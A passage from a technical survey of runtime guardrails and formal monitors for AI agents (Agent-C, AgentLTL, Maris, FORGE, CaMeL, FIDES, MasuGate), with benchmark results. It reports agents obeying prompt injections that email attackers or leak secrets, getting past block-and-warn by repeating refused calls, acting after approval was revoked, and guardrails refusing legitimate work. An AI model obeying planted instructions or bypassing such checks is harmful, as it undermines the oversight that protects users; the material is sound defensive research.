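Agent-C can also change how the model writes the call. It has the model generate the tool's name first and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and generates it again. Z3 then checks the complete call. If the check fails, Agent-C returns to the point before the tool's name and tries again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation so that the model can change its plan.

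This method needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Developers have these for models they run themselves, but commercial providers don't supply them. With Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C therefore waits for a complete call, checks it and resends the whole prompt if it fails the check. This is just as strict but less efficient. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, resending the prompt raised the average output from 359 to 600 tokens per step and lowered the share of tasks completed from 42.1% to 36.5%.

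Unlike a plain refusal, steering can lead the agent to make a compliant call it didn't intend. At event 9, for example, refund(order 7, 150) would comply because order 7 has an approval, and refund(order 8, 100) would comply because it isn't above the threshold, but neither is the refund the agent meant to make. A refusal that explains the missing approval is probably more likely to make the agent ask for one.

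Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They compared it with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a written policy, and AgentSpec, a rule language built from triggers and checks. The table covers the 115 retail tasks.

| Agent | Followed the policy | Followed the policy and completed the task |
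|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

The 100% follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C rejects every call that breaks its formulas. The last column is more informative, and the gain there was much smaller for the stronger model. On the 50 airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of these runs on its own and in none with Agent-C.

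### AgentLTL's approval rule

AgentLTL combines LTL operators with quantifiers over lists taken from the trace, such as all refunded orders. To evaluate "for every refunded order", it builds the list and checks the formula once for each order. Its built-in tests can compare the sequence of events or the values in them, but not both.

Before(approve, refund) is true if the first approval precedes the first refund. It ignores order numbers, so it would let event 9 through. CalledWith(approve, {order: 8}) does check the number, which suggests the formula

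```
FORALL o IN refunded_orders. CalledWith(approve, {order: o})
```

However, CalledWith searches the whole trace, so the formula accepts a refund that a supervisor approves only afterwards. The formula also can't block a refund in advance, because AgentLTL blocks a call only if no later event could repair the violation, and a later approval would repair this one. Adding "always" or "eventually" doesn't help, because the built-in tests, as *AgentLTL* defines them, give the same answer at every position in a trace.

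The rule's author has to write an open predicate, a function in ordinary code that receives the trace and the current position:

```
def approved(trace, i, metrics):
    call = trace[i]
    if call.name != "refund" or call.args["amount"] <= 100:
        return True
    return any(c.name == "approve"
               and c.args["order"] == call.args["order"]
               for c in trace[:i])
```

The formula "always approved" then blocks event 9. As with within_limit, nearly all of the rule is in Python. Checking the 30-minute limit would need extra data, because AgentLTL's trace records each call's name, arguments, result and position but not its time.

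### What blocking calls changed

AgentLTL's benchmark has 12 procedures that involve ordering, branching and repetition. In one, the agent must keep calling a tool until a running total reaches a target. In another, it must send each number in a list to one of two tools, depending on whether the number is even. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as tool_a, so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. A correct run takes 2 to 50 calls.

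A program generates the formulas for each task from a correct run. The compliance score is the weighted share of formulas that the agent satisfies. Seven open models each made 360 runs in every setting. Without blocking, they satisfied 86% to 98% of the checks on call counts but only 11% to 69% of the checks on overall order.

In the "block-and-warn" setting, AgentLTL refuses a violating call and warns the model.

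| Model | Compliance without blocking | With block-and-warn | Correct answers without blocking | With block-and-warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 51% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 56% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 33% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43% | 40% |
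| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 99% | 84% |

With blocking, compliance rose for five of the seven models, but the share of correct answers fell for five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer by the wrong procedure, and blocking made it follow the required procedure more closely but answer correctly less often. Fewer correct answers may be acceptable if blocking prevents an unapproved refund. For a rule about the preferred order of two searches, it would be better to log violations and let the calls run.

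Block-and-warn is also unsuitable for a spending limit, because an agent could make a forbidden payment by immediately repeating the exact call that AgentLTL refused. A stricter setting blocks the repeated call too and ends the run after three violations of the same formula. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of correct answers fell to 33% in that setting.

A separate experiment tested whether answers were grounded in what the agent had actually read. Three models answered questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python projects. The formula requires every file and name in the answer to appear in a file the agent opened. With the default instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the formula. Stricter instructions raised the number of grounded answers, mostly because the models refused more often. A refusal satisfies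 the formula because it names no files or functions.

The score can also serve as a training reward. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 300 short tasks with a reward that was half compliance, a quarter correctness and a quarter similarity to a correct run. On two procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and average compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. The compliance score's contribution is unclear because the other two parts of the reward also favour good runs. Average compliance of 0.80 leaves many violations, so a trained model still needs a monitor.

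### Maris runs MonPoly in front of the agents

Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Maris*, present a guardrail for systems in which several agents exchange messages. Its rules are in MFOTL, so it can express the whole approval rule:

```
(refund(agent, amount, order) AND amount > 100) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS s. ONCE[0,1800] approve(s, order))
```

The limit of 1,800 seconds is 30 minutes, and s is the supervisor. At event 9, Maris adds the proposed refund to the log and runs MonPoly, which finds no approval of order 8 and reports a violation.

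Each Maris rule specifies whether to block an action, allow it with a warning, or mask it by replacing chosen fields with a placeholder before delivery. Maris requires agents to send messages with named fields and records a separate event for each recipient, so the same message can reach one agent in full and another with a patient's phone number masked.

One of the rules in Cui and colleagues' tests is for a hospital system that sends text messages to patients. With shortened names, it is

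```
send_messages(a, text, patients) IMPLIES
  (EXISTS b, c, lo, hi. ONCE[0,3600] get_patients(b, c, hi, lo))
```

One rule lets an agent send messages only if some agent has queried the patient database in the past hour, to avoid contacting people who have since opted out. But the variable "patients" appears only in the part of the rule about sending messages, so any recent query satisfies the rule. An agent could look up diabetes patients and then write to a list from last week. Variables prevent this kind of mistake only if the rule uses them to connect the message to the query.

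Another rule lets an agent read a supplier's data if the supplier has consented at some point and has never revoked consent, so a supplier that revokes consent and later grants it again stays blocked forever. The formula `(NOT revoke(s)) SINCE consent(s)` would fix this. The syntax table in *Maris* describes the arguments of SINCE in the opposite order from MonPoly's definition, which people writing rules should follow.

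### Maris's tests and overhead

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on the hospital system, a supply-chain assistant called OptiGuide and a travel-booking system, with 20 tasks each. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Without Maris, 80% of the hospital tasks leaked patient data to an agent that didn't need it, and every travel task leaked flight customers' personal data to the hotel agent. With Maris, neither leak occurred and the agents completed all the tasks.

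To test the one-hour rule, the researchers shifted timestamps so that the database query was too old, and Maris detected every violation. They give no success rate for tasks in which the rule should have allowed the message, so the results don't show how often Maris wrongly blocks messages.

| System | Checks per task | Time spent on enforcement | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 14 | 0.32 s | 6.8 s |
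| OptiGuide | 3 | 0.05 s | 4.2 s |
| Travel | 61 | 2.06 s | 22.8 s |

This comes to between 15 and 34 milliseconds per check, far more than the 0.014 milliseconds per event that MonPoly needed on the Nokia log. The checks are probably slower because Maris restarts MonPoly for each one and, for rules with a time window, gives it the full history. Even at the Nokia speed, rereading the 500,000 payments in the earlier estimate for the spending rule would take about seven seconds per check. An application should instead keep one monitor running and save its state.

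Rereading the log also repeats old violations. If a rule warns about an action without blocking it, the action stays in the history, and MonPoly reports it at every later check. In the design Cui and colleagues describe, any output from MonPoly is treated as a violation by the new action, so harmless actions would also trigger warnings. The program should consider only violations at the newest time-point.

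Other researchers have run MonPoly on agents' logs rather than in front of the tools. Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu on the same recorded runs, and each tool reported 347 violations. They also used MonPoly to count actions in a sliding window, and it raised an alarm at the third action within six hours but not when the same actions were further apart. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a hand-written monitor and uses MonPoly to check it. MonPoly raised the six expected alarms and no others. This arrangement combines a fast check before each call with an independent check of the log. The system's enforcement checks took about 1.4 microseconds when they needed only a table lookup.

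### The three languages on the five rules

An obligation is an action that a rule requires later, such as the message after a refund.

| System | Variables | Time bounds | Sums and counts | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | yes | no | no | yes, without a deadline |
| AgentLTL | yes, over lists taken from the trace | in steps, not seconds | calls per tool; sums in Python | at the end of the run or within a number of steps |
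| Maris | yes | yes, for the past | MonPoly has both, but Maris's syntax table lists neither | no |

The next table shows what each language lacks for each rule.

| Rule | Agent-C | AgentLTL | Maris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rule | a sum and a clock | a built-in sum and a clock | SUM in its documented syntax |
| Email rate rule | a count and a clock | a clock, since its count covers the whole run | CNT in its documented syntax |
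| Approval rule | a clock | a built-in test for order and value together, and a clock | nothing |
| Confirmation rule | a deadline and a way to find the customer | a clock and a test that links the message to the refund | EVENTUALLY and a timer |
| Address rule | nothing | a built-in test of whether the page came first | nothing |

Agent-C can fill some of these gaps with state functions, which read current data from the tools. For example, a function could return the account's total for the past 24 hours or the minutes since an order's approval. These functions need their own tests, as within_limit does.

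State functions don't work for the confirmation rule because Agent-C's After operator can compare only the arguments of the two calls. It can't look up which customer owns order 8, so the message would have to include the order number. If the agent tries to finish without sending the message, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, and the customer still doesn't receive it. Agent-C's proof of compliance doesn't cover runs that end this way.

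For the address rule, Agent-C needs only the untrusted addresses as recorded events:

```
NOT Seq(untrusted_address(address = x1), True,
        send_email(to = x2), x1 == x2)
```

AgentLTL can use the formula "for every untrusted address, no email to it", which correctly blocks event 7. But suppose the agent emails a customer at 09:00 and finds the same address on an untrusted page at 10:00. The formula ignores order, so it is now false and no later event can make it true. AgentLTL would then refuse every further call, even those unrelated to email. An open predicate that checks only earlier pages would avoid this.

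Maris could probably enforce the spending and email rate rules with little extra work because it passes its formulas to MonPoly. Each payment would still need its own identifier.

Adding EVENTUALLY[0,600] would not be enough for the confirmation rule, because Maris runs MonPoly only when an agent proposes an action. After a missed deadline, MonPoly would report the old refund when the agent proposed its next action, and Maris would block that action, which might be the late message. None of the three systems can send the message on its own, so this rule needs a proactive enforcer such as EnfGuard or a timer in the application.

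## Rules about where a value came from

The address rule forbids sending email to an address "learned from" an untrusted page, which can mean several things. An **appearance rule** forbids sending to an address that appeared on the page. An **influence rule** forbids sending to an address that the agent chose because of the page, even if the page didn't contain it. A **leak rule** applies to the whole message and forbids sending it outside the company if it depends on both untrusted and secret data.

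The table compares them on four emails. Only the last email contains secret data.

| Email | Appearance rule | Influence rule | Leak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 7 of the example log, to x@example.net | block | block | allow |
| A page says "write to the company's auditor", and the agent finds the auditor's address in the company's records | allow | block | allow |
| The user asks for an email to Kim, whose address is also on a page the agent has read | block | allow | allow |
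| The user gives an accountant's address and asks the agent to send her the payroll file and a summary of a web page | allow | allow | block |

The leak rule allows event 7 because an email without secrets can't leak any, although it could still be part of a fraud.

### Matching the text of an address

The ONCE formula given earlier for the address rule is enough for the appearance rule. Allowing the email to Kim takes one more kind of event, user_address(x), for each address in the user's own request:

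```
ALWAYS FORALL x, id.
  (send_email(x, id) AND ONCE untrusted_address(x))
    IMPLIES ONCE user_address(x)
```

Under this rule, the agent may write to an address from an untrusted page only if the user has also named it. This exception is weak because if a user pastes a suspicious email into the chat and asks what it means, every address in that email counts as one the user named.

Xiao and colleagues tested a similar check in ContrAgent, which compares the text of a call's arguments with the text of earlier tool outputs (value matching). ContrAgent treats a target as untrusted if the target, or a domain it contains, appears in a tool output but not in the user's request. It blocks a call with side effects if the target is both untrusted and outside the set of legitimate targets for the task. At event 7, it would match x@example.net to the page from event 4 and block the email.

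The researchers applied this check to recorded AgentDojo runs by 22 models. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0% to 5.3%, and the check wrongly blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. For GPT-4o, an old model that was unusually easy to attack, the share fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed one fewer task. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds. Because the runs were recorded, the researchers couldn't see what an agent would have done after a refusal, so they counted every blocked attack as stopped and every blocked task as failed.

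The 0.8% is probably too optimistic for a real deployment. Xiao and colleagues defined the legitimate targets using the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the side effects that each task should have. A company has no reference solution for a new request, so it would have to work out the legitimate targets from the request and its own records, and would sometimes get them wrong.

Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it put the attacker's text in its answer. The other 18% led to calls, like the email to the auditor in the table, whose arguments were all legitimate values.

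Value matching also fails when the agent rewrites the value. A page can give the address x@example.net as "x at example dot net" or in Base64, a common text encoding. A capable model will work out the address, but the string "x@example.net" never appears in a tool output. String comparison therefore can't meet the standard set by Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Agentic Data Environments* that a rule about data flow should apply whatever form the data takes, whether it passes through a database query, a Python program, a file or a prompt.

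Reversing the rule avoids much of the problem:

```
ALWAYS FORALL x, id.
  send_email(x, id) IMPLIES ONCE trusted_address(x)
```

Here the application records an address as trusted if it comes from the user's request or the company's records. Disguising an attacker's address does not put it in a trusted source. But the agent can no longer write to a supplier whose address it finds online, even when the user asks it to. The application could ask the user to confirm the address in that case.

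### Influence that passes through several steps

Neither formula covers the influence rule. Suppose the agent reads a page, writes a summary to a file, reads the file the next day and then chooses an email recipient. To connect the email to the page, a monitor has to track that the email depends on the file, the file on the summary and the summary on the page.

A first-order formula can describe a chain of two links, or of ten, but the rule's author has to fix the maximum length in advance. First-order logic cannot express "connected by a chain of any length", which logicians call transitive closure. Zingg and colleagues conjecture that MFOTL can't express it either, and they extended the logic and VeriMon with a recursive definition, meaning one that refers to itself. If the application records depends(e, d) whenever event e may depend on an earlier event d, the search for violations is

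```
LETPAST tainted(e) :=
     untrusted_input(e)
  OR (PREVIOUS tainted(e))
  OR (EXISTS d. depends(e, d) AND PREVIOUS tainted(d))
IN send_email(x, e) AND tainted(e)
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, was already tainted, or depends on a tainted event. The definition refers to itself only under PREVIOUS, so the monitor can always compute the current answer from earlier ones.

In one example, Zingg and colleagues use the same pattern to trace an intrusion through a computer network. A machine is tainted if a chain of messages connects it to an outside address and every machine on the chain raises an alert within an hour of being contacted. The formula combines recursion with a time limit, which would also be useful for agents. However, the table of tainted events in the LETPAST formula above never shrinks, so checks could slow down during a long run.

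### FORGE's event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guardrail that records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph. It draws an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A tool's result depends on the call, the call depends on the model's message requesting it, and that message depends on everything in the model's prompt.

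If one conversation saves text to a file and another reads it, the graph needs an edge from the write to the read. Leaving out such an edge can hide an attack, though adding unnecessary edges can cause false blocks. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that keeps this history when an agent stores content and later retrieves it.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. A rule `A :- B, C` means that A holds if B and C both hold. For the influence rule, three rules are enough:

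```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a).
```

The second rule is recursive because Tainted appears on both sides. A Datalog program applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. This always ends if the set of starting facts is finite.

Event 4 of the example log passes because fetching a page is not an external send. When the page arrives, FORGE adds it to the graph as untrusted input. At event 7 the agent requests the email, and the relevant facts are

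```
UntrustedInput(page4).
DependsOn(request7, page4).
DependsOn(email7, request7).
ExternalSend(email7).
```

where request7 is the model's message and email7 is the proposed call. The rules then produce four new facts:

| New fact | Reason |
|---|---|
| Tainted(page4) | the page is untrusted |
| Tainted(request7) | the page was in the prompt when the model wrote the request |
| Tainted(email7) | the email comes from that request |
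| Deny(email7) | the email is tainted and goes outside the company |

FORGE reaches this verdict before the email goes out. It first waits until its policy engine has received every recorded event that the call may depend on, because otherwise the engine could evaluate the rules without page4. If the rules produce both Allow and Deny for a call, Deny takes priority.

The leak rule needs a second label, HasSecret, which spreads along the same edges from sensitive files:

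```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Event 7 passes this rule unless the agent has also read something secret. In a small test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini summarised a document in which an attacker had planted instructions. With only a written warning against leaking data, it emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With the leak rule, it never emailed them and still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

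Labels like these work best when a secret is in one identifiable place. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that computes a department's total travel expenses, then the same total without one employee. Both queries comply with a rule that permits only totals, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals that employee's expenses.

### Why a whole conversation becomes tainted

A language model's output doesn't show which parts of the prompt affected it, so FORGE has to treat all of them as if they did. Every call in the conversation after event 4 is therefore tainted. The three-rule version above would block any later email to an outside address, including one to a customer the user had named. A similar rule for payments would block event 6, even though the page didn't affect it.

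Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a policy that checks where individual arguments came from. With simplified names, its rule for destinations is

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a),
           Destination(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

A destination is anchored if it appears in the user's request or in a trusted record. This is the reversed address rule from above, limited to tainted calls. It blocks event 7 and allows the email to Kim. Another rule blocks tainted calls with an empty destination field, because a call without a destination would otherwise pass the check.

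The auditor's address is anchored too, so the destination rule would allow that email. The policy also sorts actions into classes, such as deletions and cancellations, and allows an action only if the user asked for that class of action. If sending email is one of the classes, this rule blocks the message to the auditor when the user asked for no email, but not when the user asked for an email to someone else.

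When the user describes a target without naming it, as in "delete the largest file", FORGE finds the largest file in the listing that the tool returned and requires the call to name that file. With this check alone, an agent could delete the right file, read the listing again, and then delete the next-largest file. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that blocks the call if the largest file in any listing in the conversation differs from the one named in the call.

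*Agent-Sentry* (2026) draws a separate edge for each argument of a call, so an email's address and its text have separate histories. If it can't identify an argument's source, it treats the source as hostile.

### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows results for agents that also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The reminder alone reduced the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%.

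| Protection added to the reminder | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool allowlist | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, labels on the whole conversation | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks on individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Checking individual arguments nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with labelling the whole conversation, and let through about as few attacks. But it still reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points compared with no checking. An allowlist reduced it by half as much and let through 3.1% of attacks, which may be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms but not for one that can move money.

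Most of the remaining 0.9% did no damage. AgentDojo counts one of its attacks as successful if the agent merely attempts certain calls, and FORGE had blocked all of those calls. Excluding these cases lowers the figure to 0.2%. In all the cases that are left, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check.

FORGE refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack (31%), and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151. Some of the refusals may have stopped the agent's own mistakes, but 31% is still far higher than the false-block rate of 0.8% in ContrAgent's replay. The two tests used different rules and models, though much of the difference probably comes from ContrAgent's access to the reference solutions.

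FORGE did better on customer service, where its rules mostly covered eligibility, payment methods and the order of steps. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 had the largest gain on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%.

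With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds measured on FORGE's server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program, so speed is not an obstacle.

### CaMeL and FIDES follow labels through the plan

Two other systems reduce false blocks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. They can then label individual values instead of the whole conversation.

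CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to confirm an order with the contact on a supplier's page. The plan could be

```
page = fetch_page("vendor.example")
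addr = ask_quarantined("Find the contact address", page)
send_email(addr, "We confirm our order.")
```

An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Text on the page can change addr, but it can't add another tool call. Before the last line runs, a policy function checks the labels on addr and blocks the email because addr came from the page. This works even if the address appears as "x at example dot net", because the labels don't depend on how the value is spelled.

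The refusal also blocked legitimate work, since the user had asked for exactly this email. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. Their extension, CaMeLoT, which checks the plan before any tool runs, completed 51. There were 17 tasks that both systems blocked. In another 22, both allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger model would probably do better on those 22.

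CaMeL's policies check the current call and its labels, so they are poorly suited to rules about order, such as the approval rule. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic for such rules. For the plan above, it would find the untrusted recipient without fetching the page, then prompt the model to repair the plan. But it can't check facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file, so CaMeL's own checks remain in place.

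*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES replaces each untrusted result with a variable name, and the model can tell the email tool to send the variable's contents without reading them. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message, so the agent can email a summary of a web page to the person the user named.

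When the next step depends on untrusted text, a separate model can answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". The main model then receives only one bit from the text, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed in each setting when there were no attacks.

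| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels on the whole conversation | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than whole-conversation labels on all but the travel tasks. The travel policy allowed many of the necessary tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so hiding results gained nothing, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged, no attack succeeded against either agent with a policy.

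In FORGE's test, the 33.2% for whole-conversation labels came from applying FIDES's policy to an ordinary agent, without hiding anything in variables. The figure therefore fairly measures that policy, but not FIDES as a complete system.

Labels on values don't cover every kind of influence. Suppose a user says, "If the supplier's page reports a delay, write to Kim; otherwise, write to Lee." Both addresses come from the user, so both are trusted, but the page determines who gets the email. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of indirect flow. They argue that preventing it completely would rule out almost any public action after the agent has read something secret.

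NeuroTaint tries to detect indirect influence as well as copied content. On a 400-scenario benchmark that its developers built, it found 93.5% of the flows from a source to an action, and 92.1% of its reports were correct. It examines a run only after it has finished, so it can help investigate event 7 but can't stop the email.

### Combining provenance with time limits

FORGE's Datalog has no built-in notion of time. Palumbo and colleagues suggest adding operators like those in metric first-order temporal logic, so that policy writers could express rate limits and deadlines without managing timestamps themselves. For now, a company that uses FORGE for the address rule needs another monitor for the spending and email rate rules, and a call should run only if both monitors allow it.

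Some rules need provenance and time together. A company might let its agent write to addresses that it finds online, but only once an hour. FORGE or a similar tool could work out which emails depend on untrusted pages, and the application could record tainted(id) at the same time-point as each of them. MonPoly can then do the counting:

```
ALWAYS FORALL n.
  (n <- CNT id  ONCE[0,1h) (send_email(x, id) AND tainted(id)))
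    IMPLIES n <= 1
```

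## Limits shared by agents that act at the same time

Two agents acting at the same moment can break a shared limit even if the rule is correct and each check applies it correctly. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent requests a 1-credit transfer from Alice's account while another requests a 1-credit transfer from Bob's. If both checks run before either transfer is recorded, both requests pass and the team spends 11 credits.

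| Step | Alice's agent | Bob's agent | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the check reads 9 and allows the transfer | – | 9 |
| 2 | – | the check reads 9 and allows the transfer | 9 |
| 3 | the transfer runs | – | 10 |
| 4 | – | the transfer runs | 11 |

The example comes from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, by Yuxiang Peng and Xiaodi Wu. They use the term stale authorization for acting on a permission after the facts it was based on have changed. Such flaws are generally called time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies them in agents.

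One transfer changes only Alice's balance and the other only Bob's, so neither account shows the conflict. Both transfers count toward the team's total, but each check read that total before its transfer began, so a database that compares only the transfers finds no conflict. Adding 1 to the total twice also causes no error.

The spending rule fails in the same way if agents in two conversations pay from account A through separate copies of a guardrail. A single gateway that checks calls one at a time prevents this.

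Human approval can lengthen the gap from milliseconds to hours. If a supervisor takes an hour to approve Alice's transfer, other agents may spend the last credit in the meantime. The approval was reasonable when the agent asked for it, but making the transfer now would bring the total to 11.

### Locks, transactions, reservations and rechecks

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
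| Global lock | only one call at a time can go through its check and effect | unrelated calls wait |
| Database transaction | the check, the transfer and the new total succeed or fail together | the transfer has to happen in the same database |
| Reservation | the amount counts towards the limit before the transfer runs | an unused reservation can block other calls |
| Recheck | the rule is evaluated again as part of the effect | a call can fail after a person has approved it |

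Locks are awkward when agents hold them during model inference. *Position* (2026) points out that inference takes seconds to minutes, while database transactions take microseconds. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tell an agent about a conflicting change and let it repair its plan. On ten workloads, this was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and correctness was within 5% of that of the serial runs. A hard spending limit can't depend on an agent's judgment in this way, but a guardrail doesn't need to hold a lock for long, because the model has already written the call when the check starts.

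A recheck has to be part of the same indivisible step as the effect, or it only shortens the gap between the check and the effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with coding agents that tried to publish software after their approval had been revoked. A service that checked only the software's version accepted all 12 releases, and one that also rechecked the approval accepted none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the recheck, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

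The recheck must also find a single approval that meets every condition. Suppose approval 3 is valid but covers version 7 of a support ticket, while approval 4 covers version 8 but a supervisor has revoked it. A program that checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval of version 8 would find both and wrongly allow a change to version 8.

### The steps of a reservation

Suppose account A has paid out $900 in the past 24 hours and two agents each request $100. A reservation for the first request works as follows:

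1. **Reserve.** In one short transaction, the gateway adds up completed payments and open reservations. The new payment fits, so the gateway stores a reservation for $100 with an identifier and an expiry time. The second agent's request now fails, because $900 + $100 + $100 is above the limit.
2. **Recheck and mark as sent.** Just before contacting the bank, the gateway confirms that the reservation is still open and any approval is still valid. In the same transaction, it marks the reservation as sent.
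3. **Pay.** The gateway sends the payment with the reservation's identifier.
4. **Settle.** If the bank confirms the payment, the reservation becomes a completed payment. If the bank confirms that it failed, the gateway releases the $100.

Expiry should release a reservation only if the gateway never marked it as sent. If the gateway crashes after step 1, the $100 becomes available again at the expiry time. If it crashes after step 2, the reservation has to count against the limit until the bank's records show whether the payment went through, as with any payment that times out.

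*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar procedure for agents' calls to outside services. The system reserves the most that a call could use, then counts the amount actually used against the limit. If it can't determine what happened and has no better measurement, it counts the maximum. It releases the reservation only if there is proof that the call never started, and neither a timeout nor a crashed process is sufficient proof.

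### Splitting the limit in advance

A company can also give each agent its own part of the limit. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another transfers part of its own budget to that agent, so the two can't spend the same money. The arithmetic still needs care. An early version accepted negative transfers, which let an agent increase its own budget.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared several designs using three simultaneous calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 0.023 cents, but the program reserved 0.031 cents to be safe.

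| Design | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The safe designs left part of the smaller, 60-unit budget unused. Two calls would have used 46 units, but reserving units for both required 62. Splitting the budget gave each agent 20 units, too few for any call. The trials were nearly identical repetitions, so they show how the failure happens but not how often in practice. Khan also collected 110 reports of budget problems in agent software, and 11 of them involved this kind of race.

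### MasuGate's correctness condition

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, keeps the rules separate from the code that moves money, but coordinates the two. Its correctness condition is policy-state serializability. Every committed effect must be explainable as authorized against the state immediately before it. More precisely, there must be some order in which the calls could have run one at a time, with these properties:

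- If one call finished before another began, it comes first.
- Each decision, whether to allow or deny, is the one the rules give for the state just before that call.
- The effects and the final state are the same as in the real run.

The two transfers that bring the total to 11 fail this test. Whichever goes first brings the total to 10, so the rules would deny the other.

To meet the condition, MasuGate needs declarations of which calls affect one another's checks. The team that maintains the budget database declares that the function for reading the research team's spending uses `team-budget:research`, and that a transfer by the research team changes it. MasuGate then coordinates calls whose declarations share a name and lets the others run in parallel. If a declaration omits a name, or a script changes the budget without going through MasuGate, the guarantee no longer holds.

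An ordinary database transaction can meet the same condition, but the rule is then part of the transaction's code. Peng and Wu made five changes to a policy, such as adding a limit per agent and extending the window to seven days. They had to change 22 lines of trusted code with a hand-written transaction, compared with 4 lines of trusted code and 18 lines of policy with MasuGate.

### MasuGate's tests

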